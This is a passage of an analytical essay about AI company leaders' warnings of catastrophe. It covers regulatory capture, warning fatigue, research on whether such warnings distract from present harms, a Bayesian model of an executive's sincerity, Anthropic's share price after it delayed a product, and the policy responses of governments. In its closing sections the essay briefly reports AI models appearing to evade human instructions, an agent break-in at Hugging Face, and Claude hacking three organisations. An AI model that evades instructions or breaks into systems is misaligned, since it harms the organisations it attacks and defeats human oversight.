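Ng made the charge of regulatory capture in 2023, and Tech Trenches has since made a newer version of it. It argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days, while a challenger would face the same requirements with much less money. This is true of companies about to reach the frontier, but Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller ones, and a challenger would already need plenty of money to train a frontier model. Congress had not passed any such rules by the end of November 2026, so any harm from capture at the federal level was still hypothetical.

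Repeated warnings might also lead people to stop listening. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 now look exaggerated, and each new alarm reminds sceptics of the old ones. Research on tornado warnings suggests that this can be dangerous. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. But unlike a tornado warning, a warning about superintelligence usually has no date, so people can't tell as easily when it has failed.

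Opinion polls don't show much fatigue so far. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and stayed at about half in 2024 and 2025. The warnings of 2023 and the arrival of ChatGPT could each explain the rise. The plateau is more informative, because public concern did not noticeably fall even though company heads spoke much less about extinction in those two years.

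### Do warnings distract from present harms?

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction argument in a 2025 paper in PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits.

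The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe in any case.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which people have a fixed capacity for worry. But the experiments tested headlines, not speeches by company leaders, whom some people would trust less and others more. They also measured what people said soon after reading. Legislators have limited time, so a committee could neglect algorithmic bias even if its members were as worried about it as before.

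Swoboda and colleagues (2025) approached the same question by breaking the argument into premises. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislative proposals.

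The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today's AI if it has these effects. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found little support for most of this. Executives were powerful in policy debates long before anyone discussed AI and extinction. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their brands. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased outputs from its image generator "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same year that he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. Searches for AI ethics had also held steady or grown, as had funding for organisations that work on it.

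These examples show that politicians and companies can attend to both kinds of risk, but not that they always do. According to the analysis, there are also real trade-offs. Cleaning biased material out of training data may reduce discrimination without reducing the risk of extinction, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose which risk to address.

Salla Westerstrand and colleagues were more critical in a 2024 article, *Talking existential risk into being*. They examined the claim that AGI is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. Using three standards from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they asked whether the claim is true, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the claim is right by shared norms. They found problems with all three, and feared that such talk would turn AI development into a strategic game that serves the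 economic interests of a few.

Their method can expose weak reasoning and hidden interests, but it can't measure how the talk affects listeners. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are better evidence on that.

A warning can also fail because listeners simplify it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. They caution that nuanced positions are difficult to promote when people fall back on familiar views of the issue. Amodei holds a nuanced position, since he wants to slow AI down but not pause it. finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) contrasts his proposal with President Trump's rejection of a pause because of competition with China. Amodei had also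 rejected a pause, partly for the same reason.

### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

A listener can estimate what a warning says about the speaker's sincerity. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that an executive is sincere or insincere about the danger. She also thinks that 90 per cent of sincere executives would issue a public warning, and so would 60 per cent of insincere ones, because warnings attract recruits and publicity. After hearing the warning, she should believe that the executive is sincere with this probability:

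*(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%*

Her confidence has risen only from 50 to 60 per cent, because an insincere executive would quite likely have said the same thing.

Now suppose the executive also delays a finished product. She thinks 40 per cent of sincere executives would do this but only 5 per cent of insincere ones, whether or not they had issued a warning. Starting from 60 per cent, she gets:

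*(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 92%*

A delay is much stronger evidence of sincerity than a warning, even though most sincere executives wouldn't delay. A sincere executive is 8 times as likely as an insincere one to delay, but only 1.5 times as likely to issue a warning. If the executive warns and then doesn't delay, an observer's confidence that the executive is sincere falls back to about 49 per cent, slightly below where it began.

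A warning can be stronger evidence of sincerity when it risks a backlash. By October 2025, a warning from Anthropic's leaders could anger officials who influenced the company's contracts. If 70 per cent of sincere executives would speak despite that risk, but only 20 per cent of insincere ones would, a warning would raise a listener's confidence that the executive was sincere from 50 to 78 per cent. Further essays by the same executive would add less evidence than the first, because the same motive probably produced them all.

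Costly acts are also weaker evidence if the company had no choice. Thezvi remarks that companies are sometimes forced to do the right thing in ways that aren't obvious. An insincere executive would make a forced delay as readily as a sincere one, so the delay should not change a listener's confidence in the executive's sincerity. A profitable delay would be only slightly more informative. If 30 per cent of insincere executives would delay because investors liked it, the listener's confidence would rise only from 60 to 67 per cent. The stock market's reaction to Anthropic's announcement matters for this reason.

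All these percentages are about sincerity. A completely sincere executive can still be wrong about the danger.

### Anthropic's shares on 30 November

Reports of how much the shares rose that day range from about 7 to 16 per cent, mainly because journalists checked the price at different times. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reported a rise of more than 3 per cent before trading opened, and finanzen.ch reported 7.83 per cent in the late morning. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reported 11 per cent shortly before the close. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) put the full-day rise at 15.9 per cent, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) put it at 15.86 per cent. The opening and closing prices below come from *Anthropic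 Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German website for private investors, and are consistent with the other reports.

| Time in New York | Price | Rise since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Friday's close | $91.88 | – |
| Monday, 8:53 a.m. | – | More than 3% |
| 9:30 a.m. (opening) | $96.71 | 5.3% |
| 11:06 a.m. | $99.07 | 7.8% |
| 3:48 p.m. | $102 | 11% |
| 4:00 p.m. (close) | $106.45 | 15.9% |

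Lotz's article about the delay was first time-stamped 9:07 a.m., so investors could probably read the news before trading opened. Part of the rise seems to have come even earlier, and EconoTimes linked it to Anthropic's upcoming entry into MSCI's indexes.

MSCI added the shares as of that day's close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* (Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that funds tracking MSCI's and other indexes could buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic's shares in the first month. Such funds often buy close to the moment of entry, so one would expect them to be buying in roughly the last quarter of an hour before the close. About 30 per cent of the day's gain came in that period, after Reuters' report.

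Other AI companies also recovered that day from a recent fall. When Reuters reported Anthropic's shares up 11 per cent, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up almost 9 per cent, and an index of chip companies was up 3.6 per cent. Anthropic had gained only about 2 to 7 percentage points more than its industry, depending on which is the fairer comparison. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* also mentions reports about the company's encryption work and speculation that its November revenue had beaten expectations.

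The shares were very volatile anyway. They had risen about 11 per cent on the previous Friday, before the essay appeared. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December.

The rise therefore shows at most that investors didn't regard the delay as a disaster, and the delay could still have lowered the company's value. The company was worth about $1.23 trillion before the day's gain, so a loss of 3 per cent would have been about $37 billion, and the day's other price movements could easily have hidden it. Investors may also have reacted weeks earlier, since Anthropic had described what seems to be the same delay in its prospectus.

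If investors did like the delay, it would be weaker evidence of Amodei's sincerity but might be good for safety, because rivals are more likely to copy a precaution that raises a company's share price than one that lowers it.

### Speech, incidents and what governments did

In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature whom two hobbits try to rouse in *The Lord of the Rings*. In Tolkien's book, the hobbits' news helps persuade the tree creatures to fight, but in the film they decide against it, and Treebeard changes his mind only when he sees the felled trees himself. Governments have behaved more like the creatures in the film, whom warnings alone did not persuade.

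In 2023 governments acted mostly because of ChatGPT. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI that April, before company leaders signed the statement on extinction risk. In May the prime minister met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and his office said they had discussed existential threats among other risks. The Bletchley summit and a state institute to test frontier models followed in November. The company heads probably had more influence on which risks the British government worried about than on whether it acted.

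The effect of the leaders' warnings on policy in Washington is harder to isolate. The White House obtained the companies' voluntary commitments in July 2023, and Biden's order on safety reporting followed in October. The order covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as the most powerful models, so the warnings about extinction can explain only part of it. Trump revoked it less than 15 months later. The European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and company heads mostly tried to soften the parts on general-purpose models.

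Two essays Amodei published in 2026 allow a rough comparison. In January he published a 20,000-word essay about the dangers of AI, and no company promised to slow down. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, he published a shorter one, and Altman and Musk backed it the same day. According to the Associated Press, watchdogs had for years been asking the industry to slow down, but pressure grew in recent months as AI models appeared to evade human instructions. The incidents seem to explain the different responses, though Amodei also asked for more in September than in January.

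Governments had done less by the end of November. Washington had a voluntary accord and planned talks with China, and Congress had several proposals but had passed no law. AP expected the Democrats' midterm victories to make tougher restrictions more likely, though people had many reasons besides AI for voting as they did.

But someone has to explain what an incident means. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, and without an explanation from people who understood the agents, a senator might have taken it for ordinary hacking. Warnings can prepare people to understand a later incident, even if nobody acts on them at the time. Scientists had been warning about CFCs for more than a decade when the ozone hole appeared, and governments agreed on a treaty within about two years.

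Companies also decide whether the public hears about many incidents, and they can easily withhold embarrassing ones. Disclosures such as Anthropic's, about the three organisations that Claude hacked, are probably more useful than another forecast of extinction because they give regulators something specific to investigate. Amodei's proposed law would make companies report serious incidents, so the public would no longer depend on a chief executive's willingness to disclose them.
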